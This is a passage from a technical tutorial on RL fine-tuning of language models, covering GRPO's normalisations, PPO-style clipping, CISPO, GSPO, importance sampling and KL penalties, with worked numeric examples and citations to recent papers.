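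Within this group, each GRPO advantage is also 0.905 times the corresponding RLOO advantage. This multiple depends on the group's standard deviation, so it varies from prompt to prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes how much weight each prompt gets without changing the ranking of its responses.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this division as a source of bias. If a reward is either 1 or 0, the standard deviation is small when nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. The paper proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which only subtracts the mean.

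Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the effect for such right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation is σ = √[k(G − k)]/G. The update for the prompt points from the average log-probability gradient of the incorrect responses towards that of the correct ones. Its size is σ times the difference between them under GRPO, and σ² times the difference without the division. For groups of eight this gives:

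| Correct responses | GRPO advantage if correct | GRPO advantage if incorrect | Multiplier, GRPO | Multiplier, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero, and programs treat the result as zero.

Verma objects that the division favours prompts at the extremes over evenly split ones, "where the real information is". In the table, however, an evenly split prompt still has the largest multiplier under GRPO, although with the division its lead over a prompt with one correct response in eight shrinks from 2.3 times to 1.5 times.

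The division also changes what training maximises. With large groups and a success rate of p on each prompt, Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the mean alone raises the average of p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result they credit to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of that function is 1/√[p(1 − p)], so an improvement of one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate. Both averages are highest when the model solves every prompt, but the division changes which prompts training prioritises.

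Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. If groups are very large, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the answers in small groups at these extremes are often all correct or all incorrect. Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

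*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines another effect of small groups. Even with the division, GRPO understates the advantage of a correct response on a very hard prompt and overstates it on a very easy one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct response would have a normalised advantage of about 10 with unlimited samples. In a group of eight with one success, it gets only 2.65, because the success rate in the group is 12.5% instead of 1%. On a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, the true figure is 0.1, but a group of eight with one failure gives each correct response 0.38.

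### Do hard prompts deserve the extra weight?

Lambert replies that the prompts with low variance include the hardest ones, where only a few responses succeed. Those rare successes may be the most useful examples for training the model, and removing the division gives them less weight.

A simulation by Bay and Yearick supports the idea. They trained 6,000 artificial prompts, with starting success rates taken from Big-Math, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 without its division by σ. But the simulation used no language model. Each prompt was a single adjustable number, and progress on one could not help or harm another. Dividing by σ also at least doubles the size of every update, since σ is never above 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards. Part of GRPO's lead could therefore come from faster training on all prompts, unless the learning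 rates compensated for the larger updates.

The reply also applies only to hard prompts. The division gives a prompt with a 95% success rate the same extra weight as one with a 5% success rate, and there is much less reason to favour the easier prompt. If hard prompts matter more, a developer could weight them directly.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when the scores come from a reward model. Suppose it scores four responses 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 0.99. The differences are a hundredth of those between A, B, B and C, and are probably noise, but the division gives the same advantages, from −1.508 to 0.905. This is a stronger argument against the division in RLHF than the one about difficulty, because a reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, and a group with trivial differences can produce as large an update as one with large differences.

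### What dividing by length does

GRPO's formula also averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. The derivation does not require this token average, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and its gradient is the sum of their gradients.

Samineni and colleagues argued, as described earlier, that extra length dilutes the penalty on each token of a wrong response. It also dilutes the positive signal on each token of a correct response, which favors shorter correct responses. For example, suppose two correct responses each have an advantage of +1 and two incorrect responses each have an advantage of −1, and one response of each kind is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000.

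| Response | Advantage | Weight on each token after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Incorrect, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Incorrect, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Training favours shorter responses among the correct ones and longer responses among the incorrect ones. Dr. GRPO removes this bias by dividing every response's total loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length.

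Liu and colleagues found the same fault as in GRPO in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, which divide by length although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward began rising more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also made incorrect responses to the test problems much shorter while keeping accuracy about the same.

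Length bias probably isn't the main reason that reasoning models write so much. Liu and colleagues also measured DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses to 500 mathematics questions. DeepSeek trained this model with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Correct responses averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from the trained model, while incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both increased about eightfold, whereas the bias alone should have favoured shorter correct responses. The comparison is rough because the questions the trained model still got wrong were mostly harder.

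Other experiments also find little effect on accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Removing both divisions gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The average gain was smaller than the difference between the two runs. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends after removing the length bias. Neither experiment rules out a larger effect in longer training. If a model's responses keep growing but its accuracy doesn't improve, removing the divisions is still a sensible first step, as Verma recommends, because it takes only a small change to the code.

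### How the update differs from supervised fine-tuning

In code, the policy gradient looks almost the same as supervised fine-tuning. For a group of G responses, the program minimises

loss = −(1/G) Σ_i A_i ln π_θ(y_i | x)

treating the advantages A_i as fixed numbers. If a contractor wrote the responses and every A_i were 1, this would be the fine-tuning loss from the first section, averaged over examples. Reinforcement learning keeps the same gradient of the log-probability but applies it to the model's own responses, with weights that can be positive or negative.

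If a contractor provides B in the running example, the fine-tuning gradient on the three raw scores is −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. A step of size 1 raises B's probability from 0.3 to 0.564 and the expected reward to 1.41, compared with 1.226 for the exact policy gradient. Fine-tuning raises the expected reward more because someone already knew that B was the best response. If the contractor had written C, the step would have raised C's probability instead, even though C is a worse response, because the fine-tuning loss contains no reward.

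Fine-tuning on the model's own best responses lies between the two. RAFT, one such method, samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains on it as if it were an example. Given responses A, B, B and C, it would give one B a weight of 1 and ignore the rest. RLOO uses all four, with weights of −0.333, 1, 1 and −1.667, so the model also learns from the responses that did badly. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat RAFT on every dataset and model they tested and was less affected by noisy rewards.

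RAFT reinforces the response it selects even when every response is poor. If all four samples were C, RAFT would train the model to write C more often, while RLOO would give each sample an advantage of zero and leave the model unchanged.

Negative weights carry a risk that fine-tuning doesn't have. The fine-tuning loss can't fall below zero, but with a negative advantage the loss has no lower limit and keeps falling as the response's probability approaches zero. This does little harm with fresh samples, because a response that has become rare seldom appears in the next batch. If the algorithm keeps training on the same batch, the response stays in the data and every step lowers its probability further.

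## Learning from earlier samples: importance ratios and clipping

Generating responses takes much of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers want to use each batch for several updates. The plain policy gradient doesn't allow this because it averages over responses from the current policy, which changes with every update. Training is *on-policy* when the responses come from the current policy and *off-policy* when they come from anything else, such as an earlier version of the policy, another model or a human writer. Lambert notes that RLHF's policy gradient algorithms are derived as on-policy methods but are usually slightly off-policy in practice.

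One cause is the reuse of samples, since programs typically split a large batch into smaller ones and update the policy after each. Lambert says one to four steps per batch are common, but *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company MiniMax's technical report on a reasoning model, describes 16 rounds of updates on each batch.

Generation can also continue without waiting for training. A reasoning model may write from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens for one answer, and if every processor waited for the slowest response, most would sit idle. Many systems therefore use some processors to generate responses and others to train. The training processors use the most recently finished responses, and the generating processors receive new parameters only occasionally.

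Even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can give the same token different probabilities, because they do the arithmetic differently and round at different points. At MiniMax, this mismatch stopped the reward from rising. The developers traced most of the error to the model's output layer and switched that layer to higher precision. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities then rose from somewhere above 0.9 to above 0.99, and training worked.

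### Reweighting old samples

*Importance sampling* corrects for samples that come from the wrong distribution. Suppose we want the average of some quantity f under a distribution p but have samples only from q. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) gives

E_p[f(y)] = Σ_y p(y) f(y) = Σ_y q(y) [p(y)/q(y)] f(y) = E_q[(p(y)/q(y)) f(y)]

So we can average over the samples from q if we weight each by p(y)/q(y). The only condition is that q sometimes produces every response that p can produce. In RLHF, p is the current policy and q is the policy that wrote the batch, π_old. The weight is the *importance ratio*:

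ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

In the running example, the policy gradient step of size 1 changed the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.462, 0.382 and 0.156. The ratios are therefore 0.924, 1.273 and 0.780. Weighting the old samples by these ratios gives an average reward of

0.5 × 0.924 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.273 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.780 × 0 = 1.226

which is the new policy's expected reward, although the new policy has not written anything yet.

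To train on old samples, the algorithm maximises the average of ρA, where ρ is the importance ratio and A is the advantage. The gradient of ρA is ρA ∇ln π, which equals the ordinary policy gradient at the first step, when every ratio is 1. The ratio also stops the loss on a bad response from falling without limit as the algorithm reuses a batch. For C, which has an advantage of −1.1, the objective is −1.1ρ, which can't rise above zero however rare C becomes. The gradient from C also shrinks as C's probability falls.

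The weakness of importance sampling is that the ratios can become very uneven. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. Over 500 tokens, a typical response has a ratio of only 0.08, but a few have ratios so large that the average is still 1. The average squared ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. By a standard rule of thumb, this means 145 old responses are about as useful as one fresh response.

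Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. *Importance sampling with transformed weights* (2017) reduces it by setting the largest weights to a common value. This makes the estimate slightly wrong on average but much less noisy, and several of the methods below make the same trade-off.

PPO and GRPO avoid the long product by giving each token its own ratio, based only on that token's probability given the text before it. This introduces another bias. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a correct off-policy gradient must also account for the earlier text, which the old policy wrote. The later tokens' ratios don't reflect how unlikely that text is under the current policy, even if the current policy would hardly ever begin a response that way.

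### Trust regions and PPO's clip

Samples from an old policy are a reasonable guide only to policies close to it. A *trust region* is the neighbourhood around the old policy in which the algorithm relies on those samples. The idea comes from numerical optimisation, and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) made it popular in reinforcement learning in 2015. TRPO maximises the average of ρA while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed limit.

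In the running example, the step of size 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.017 nats from the old policy to the new one. With a limit of 0.01, the largest step TRPO could take in the same direction is about 0.77. Enforcing this limit in a large network takes a lot of computation because it requires information about how the KL divergence curves in many directions at once.

PPO, from 2017, replaces the limit with a change to the objective that needs only ordinary gradients. For each action it maximises

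min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A]

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A typical ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Where the clipped term is the smaller one, the objective is flat, so the action contributes no gradient.

| Advantage | Ratio below 1 − ε | Ratio in range | Ratio above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Push the probability up | Push up | No gradient |
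| Negative | No gradient | Push the probability down | Push down |

The gradient becomes zero only when a response's probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. If a good response has become less likely, perhaps because of updates for other prompts, PPO still raises its probability.

Here are the figures for the running example after the first step, with ε = 0.2 and each response treated as one action. The advantages are those of the starting policy.

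| Response | Advantage | Ratio | ρA | Clipped ratio × A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.924 | −0.092 | −0.092 | Keeps its gradient |
| B | +0.9 | 1.273 | 1.146 | 1.080 | Loses its gradient |
| C | −1.1 | 0.780 | −0.858 | −0.880 | Loses its gradient |

A second step on the same batch therefore uses only A and makes it less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, B and C both become more likely. B's ratio rises from 1.273 to 1.300, further outside the range, and C's rises from 0.780 to 0.788. The clip removes the incentive to move B further but doesn't stop B's probability from changing, so PPO's trust region is much looser than TRPO's.

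With one ratio per token, PPO would treat the tokens in response B differently. The probability of "Try" has risen from 0.8 to 0.844, a ratio of 1.055, so "Try" would keep its gradient. The ratio for "restarting" is 1.207, just outside the clipping range, so "restarting" would lose its gradient.

In one of the table's cases, when the advantage is negative and the ratio is above the range, the weight on the gradient has no upper limit. A token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.02 would get a weight of 20. Some programs add a further limit for this case, and Lambert gives 3 as the default in verl, a widely used training library.

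If the program takes only one step per batch, every ratio is 1 when it computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. The gradient of PPO's objective is then the plain policy gradient.

### Keeping the gradient for rare tokens

A limit on ratios allows much smaller changes in probability for rare tokens than for common ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit when its probability rises to 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because even a probability of 1 would give a ratio of only 1.11.

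MiniMax's developers found that this affected words that mark a change in reasoning, such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". Their base model rarely wrote these words. When one appeared in a successful response, the first update raised its ratio past the limit, and the clip excluded it from the remaining updates on that batch. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 to address this, but MiniMax's developers found this less effective with their 16 rounds of updates per batch.

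Their alternative, clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), limits the weight and leaves the gradient in place. For each token it maximises

sg[clip(ρ)] × A × ln π_θ

where sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the program treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number. MiniMax set only an upper limit. These are the weights that multiply A ∇ln π for each response in the running example, again after the first step:

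| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio, no limit | 0.924 | 1.273 | 0.780 |
| PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.924 | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO's range, 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.924 | 1.273 | 0 |
| CISPO, upper limit 1.2 | 0.924 | 1.2 | 0.780 |

CISPO keeps pushing B up and C down at every step. This preserves the batch's training signal for rare tokens, but the method has no built-in point at which the pushing stops. Limiting the weight also biases the gradient slightly.

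In a test on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps and beat GRPO by a wide margin. CISPO's inventors ran this test themselves, on one small benchmark. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training MiniMax's next models with an adapted version of CISPO.

In good responses, importance ratios oddly give less credit to tokens that have become less likely, and neither PPO nor CISPO addresses this. If one token's ratio has risen to 1.19 and another's has fallen to 0.7, the first gets 1.7 times the weight of the second. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, in which tokens that have already become more likely get the strongest push to become more likely still.

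### One ratio for the whole response

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues against token-level ratios. Importance sampling relies on averaging many samples from the same distribution, but each position in a response provides only one sample from its next-token distribution. The paper argues that the token-level ratio therefore adds noise without correcting anything, and that the noise builds up over long responses. Because the reward is given for the whole response, the paper's method computes one ratio for the whole response.

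Their method, GSPO, uses

s = [π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the root, a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. GSPO then applies PPO's clipped objective with s in place of ρ, so a response keeps or loses its gradient as a unit.

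The clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 looks narrow because s is an average per token. For a 1,000-token response, it allows the probability of the whole response to fall by 26% or rise by 49%.

Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. A single update changed about 10% of the experts that the model used for the same response, which made the token ratios fluctuate. To train properly, GRPO needed an extra procedure that recorded the old policy's choice of experts and reused it. GSPO was stable without this procedure and reached better results for the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

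It is less certain why GSPO works than that it does. Because of the root, s is no longer the weight in the importance-sampling identity. If we ignore the end-of-sequence token, the correct ratio for response B is 1.273, while s is √1.273 = 1.128. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment, on the same model, that kept GSPO's clipping but removed the ratio as a weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, which is unsurprising because ratios inside GSPO's range differ from 1 by at most 0.04%. GSPO's benefit probably comes from which responses its clipping leaves out.

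Leaving out whole responses is also wasteful. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* notes that when s is out of range, GSPO drops every token in the response, including those whose probabilities have hardly changed. Large probability shifts in the middle of a response can also cancel out in the average, leaving s in range.

### When two programs disagree

Differences between the generating and training software call for a separate correction, because they exist before the policy has changed at all. *Truncated importance sampling* weights each token by

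min(π_learner / π_sampler, C)

where both probabilities come from the same parameters, one computed by the training software and one by the generating software. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the learner gives it 0.48, the weight is 0.96. If the figures are 0.0001 and 0.001, the ratio is 10, and the usual limit of C = 2 cuts it to 2. There is no lower limit.

This weight can multiply PPO's objective. According to Lambert, careful programs then use the training software to recompute the probabilities under the old policy, so that PPO's ratio measures only how far the policy has moved. Without that step, the ratio also includes the mismatch, so it may start away from 1 and trigger the clip before any training. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that GSPO may reduce the need for recomputation, because small errors in single tokens have less effect on the probability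 of a whole response.

Another correction, score centering, addresses a side effect of off-policy samples. The proof that a baseline is harmless relied on ∇ln π averaging zero over the policy's own responses. When the responses come from a different distribution q, the average derivative with respect to the raw score of response k is q(k) − π(k). In the running example after the first step, these averages are +0.038 for A, −0.082 for B and +0.044 for C. If every response had the same positive advantage, an uncorrected update would raise A and C and lower B, moving the policy back towards its older version even though the advantages favor no response.

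Subtracting the average reward for the prompt doesn't fully remove this pull. Responses that begin with "Try" have an average advantage of +0.275, so the pull returns at the next token. Importance ratios cancel it exactly only if they aren't truncated. Score centering instead subtracts the average derivative, which the program can estimate from the sampler's most likely tokens. Lambert writes that many leading labs have quietly reported using score centering, and *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) combines it with truncated weights.

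### How much does clipping help?

In the best-known test of clipping in RLHF, from 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless dialogues. They also trained Llama-7B on the dialogues. Every algorithm took two gradient steps per batch. With PPO, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Turning it off, and then also removing the importance ratio, did not meaningfully change the reward and, if anything, raised it slightly.

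They also compared complete algorithms, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each algorithm won against the reference summaries or the human-preferred dialogue responses.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a critic, no ratio or clip | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
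| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO, trained on fixed comparisons | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The direct test, which changed little besides the clip, is better evidence about clipping than PPO's low scores. In that test, removing the clip had almost no effect. PPO's low scores may have other causes. With Llama, its dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. PPO also estimated advantages differently from the other methods.

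Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, asked the same question about mathematical reasoning. They removed the ratio and the clip from GRPO and kept its group-based advantages and its KL penalty. They trained three small models on 1,800 problems from GSM8K, with eight responses per problem and at most 512 tokens per response. The method they used, LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters, about 10% of the model's size in this case. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks, in three groups:

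| Model | English mathematics: GRPO / simplified | Chinese mathematics: GRPO / simplified | Science and technology: GRPO / simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 25.6 / 26.5 | 51.4 / 55.1 | 31.3 / 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 37.3 / 38.3 | 65.7 / 69.3 | 45.7 / 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 20.1 / 20.2 | 30.1 / 26.6 | 24.9 / 22.5 |

The simplified version scored higher in 17 of the 27 comparisons. It did better with both Qwen models but scored higher in only four of the nine comparisons with Llama. This is good evidence that clipping was unnecessary here, but much weaker evidence that removing it improves scores.

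Other parts of GRPO mattered far more. Training on raw rewards without a baseline lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on English mathematics to 30.9, below its score before training. When Carrino and colleagues used only positive advantages, the smallest model's reward and response length collapsed within 20 steps.

These findings may not carry over to large models, which Carrino and colleagues lacked the hardware to test. Both studies used small models that send every token through the whole network, and both kept responses short. Ahmadian and colleagues also took only two steps per batch, so the policy changed little between sampling and the last update. The failures at MiniMax and with Qwen3-30B-A3B involved larger models with unusual architectures, much longer responses or many more updates on each batch, all of which make ratios more erratic. Lambert suggests that GSPO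 and CISPO may matter most at large scale and show less benefit in small academic experiments.

A plain policy gradient with a good baseline is a sensible starting point for ordinary RLHF, with fairly short responses and one or two steps per batch. The corrections become worth their complexity if clipping begins to remove a large share of the gradient or the two programs' probabilities diverge.

### Fresh responses or a fixed set of comparisons?

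Training can also be entirely off-policy. DPO learns directly from a fixed set of human comparisons, and the model being trained need not have written any of the responses. This takes much less computation because the model generates no responses during training.

Fresh responses are useful because they can show what the current policy gets wrong. Suppose the fixed data compares only A with C. Training will raise A relative to C, but the data provides no direct evidence about B, the best response. A policy that samples its own responses produces B three times in ten, and B can then be scored. However, if the reward model was trained on the same comparisons of A with C, its score for B is an extrapolation. Fresh responses help only to the extent that the reward model scores them correctly, and collecting new human judgments is a separate expense.

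In Ahmadian and colleagues' results, RLOO beat DPO in all three settings, by 11.3 points on summaries and by 4.7 and 2.2 on dialogue. But PPO and REINFORCE also trained on fresh responses, and both lost to DPO on dialogue, PPO by nearly 30 points with Llama. A poor algorithm can apparently cancel the advantage of fresh responses. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because RLOO uses a separate reward model and DPO doesn't. GPT-4's possible bias toward longer answers probably doesn't explain RLOO's lead, since DPO's dialogue responses with Llama were much longer than RLOO's, at 104 tokens on average.

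Carrino and colleagues' 2026 experiments provide a closer test of where the text comes from, although they used fixed training examples and not comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K and RAFT both use the supervised loss, but RAFT applies it to the best of the model's own responses. These are the averages on English mathematics:

| Model | Fine-tuning on GSM8K | RAFT | GRPO without ratio or clip |
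|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 18.7 | 8.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.7 | 36.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 14.8 | 19.0 | 20.2 |

For the two larger models, most of the gain over fine-tuning came with switching to the model's own responses, and learning from the bad responses added a little more. For the smallest model, training only on its own best responses worked very badly. A checker also scored these responses, so the experiment avoids the reward model errors that limit how useful fresh samples are in RLHF.

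Training data can also fall anywhere between fresh samples and a fixed dataset. Yang and colleagues observe that off-policy training with a critic is well established in other areas of reinforcement learning but remains largely unexplored for language models. Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Lambert describes, goes further off-policy than PPO. It uses no ratio for responses with a positive reward and limits the ratio to between 0 and 1 for those with a negative reward. Good responses therefore keep their full weight whatever their source, while bad ones that the model has stopped writing have almost no influence.

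## The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model

In RLHF, the usual protection against a policy that exploits its reward model is a charge for moving away from the reference policy. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the prompts and the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of each nat of KL divergence. At β = 1, a change that raises the expected reward by 0.5 and moves the policy 0.2 nats is worth 0.3 overall. Lambert writes that much research on RLHF concerns how to spend a "KL budget".

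The KL penalty and PPO's clip compare the current policy with different models. The clip uses the policy that generated the latest batch, so its reference changes with every batch. If a response becomes 20% more likely in each of ten batches, it ends up about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) as likely as at the start, without ever leaving the clipping range. The KL penalty always uses the same frozen starting model, so it grows as the policy drifts. A training run can use both, either one or neither.

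### The best policy under the penalty

With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's probability under the starting model is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r = β ln Z + β ln(π*/π_ref). Substituting this for the reward in the objective, for one prompt, gives

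J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [β ln Z + β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

In the running example with β = 1, the factors exp(r) for A, B and C are 2.72, 7.39 and 1. Multiplying them by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 1.359, 2.217 and 0.2, which sum to 3.776. Dividing by that total gives 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last column uses the printer user's own scores of 1.5, 1 and 0, which the reward model misestimates, from the section on over-optimisation.

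| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | User's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.100 | 0 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 0.448 | 0.443 | 0.109 | 1.335 | 0.058 | 1.115 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 1.534 | 0.205 | 1.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.808 | 0.010 | 1.798 | 0.587 | 1.081 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.000 | 1.204 | 1.000 |

A very large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a very small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response. As before, an intermediate value is best for the user, in this case β near 1.

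If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the formula gives it zero probability in the best policy too, however high its reward. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but it can give a response a probability of one in a million. If every other response has a reward of 0, this one needs a reward of about 13.8β to take half the probability. At β = 0.05 that is only 0.69, so in theory the best policy can favour a very rare response, but training has to sample that response before it can learn to favour it.

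### Equally good responses

Right-or-wrong rewards leave many responses tied for best. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to responses A and B and 0 to C. Without a penalty, every policy that avoids C earns the maximum reward, including one that always writes A. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy with the wrong responses filtered out. Here, that policy writes A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375. In theory, even a tiny penalty preserves the reference policy's variety among correct responses.

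Real models trained this way tend to lose variety, as Yue and colleagues' pass@k results suggested. Dymetman argues that a network can't reproduce the ideal policy exactly, so training has to select among imperfect ones. In one example with five possible responses, three of them correct, one policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in their original proportions, at a KL of 0.44 nats. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same response 88% of the time, at a KL of 1.22 nats. The varied policy has the higher objective at β = 0.1 (0.886 against 0.858), but the narrow one does at β = 0.01 (0.968 against 0.926).

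*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts that goal. The paper instead divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. The policy then gives responses in proportion to their rewards even without a penalty, so in the running example it would write A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time.

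### Reading the formula as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying its prior probability by the strength of the new evidence and rescaling, and the formula for π* has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, so a smaller β makes the evidence stronger. In the running example, the prior odds of B against A are 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.6. At β = 1 the evidence favours B by a factor of 2.72, so the odds become 1.63, which matches their probabilities under π*, 0.587 to 0.360.

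On this reading, training approximates a fixed target distribution, and other methods can aim at the same target. Rejection sampling does so without changing the model's parameters. At β = 1, a program could keep every B that the reference model writes, each A with probability exp(−1) = 0.37, and each C with probability exp(−2) = 0.14. The responses it keeps would follow π* exactly, and each would take about two tries. With a real model, it could take far more tries because the best responses may be very rare.

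Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. A plain reward maximiser eventually gives only the top-scoring responses, even if it explores perfectly and the reward is exactly right. Methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. Korbak and colleagues infer that RLHF succeeds because it also matches a target distribution.

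The argument is persuasive about variety, which can't be measured by scoring each response separately. It is weaker as a case against reinforcement learning, because the penalised objective is still an expected reward, with −β ln(π/π_ref) added to each score, and most developers optimise it with policy gradients. The Bayesian reading also doesn't make the evidence reliable, because any mistake in the reward model carries over into exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading offers little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in other researchers' RLHF runs.

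*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole run, modeled as a sequence of states with one total reward. It traces the equivalence to older work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of probabilistic reasoning.

### The link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the agent keeps exploring. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how the KL penalty contains such a bonus:

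−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) ln π_ref(y)

H is the entropy, and the second term rewards responses to which the reference policy gives high probability. If the reference gives every response the same probability, the second term is constant and only the entropy bonus remains. The best policy is then a plain softmax of r/β, which at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090.

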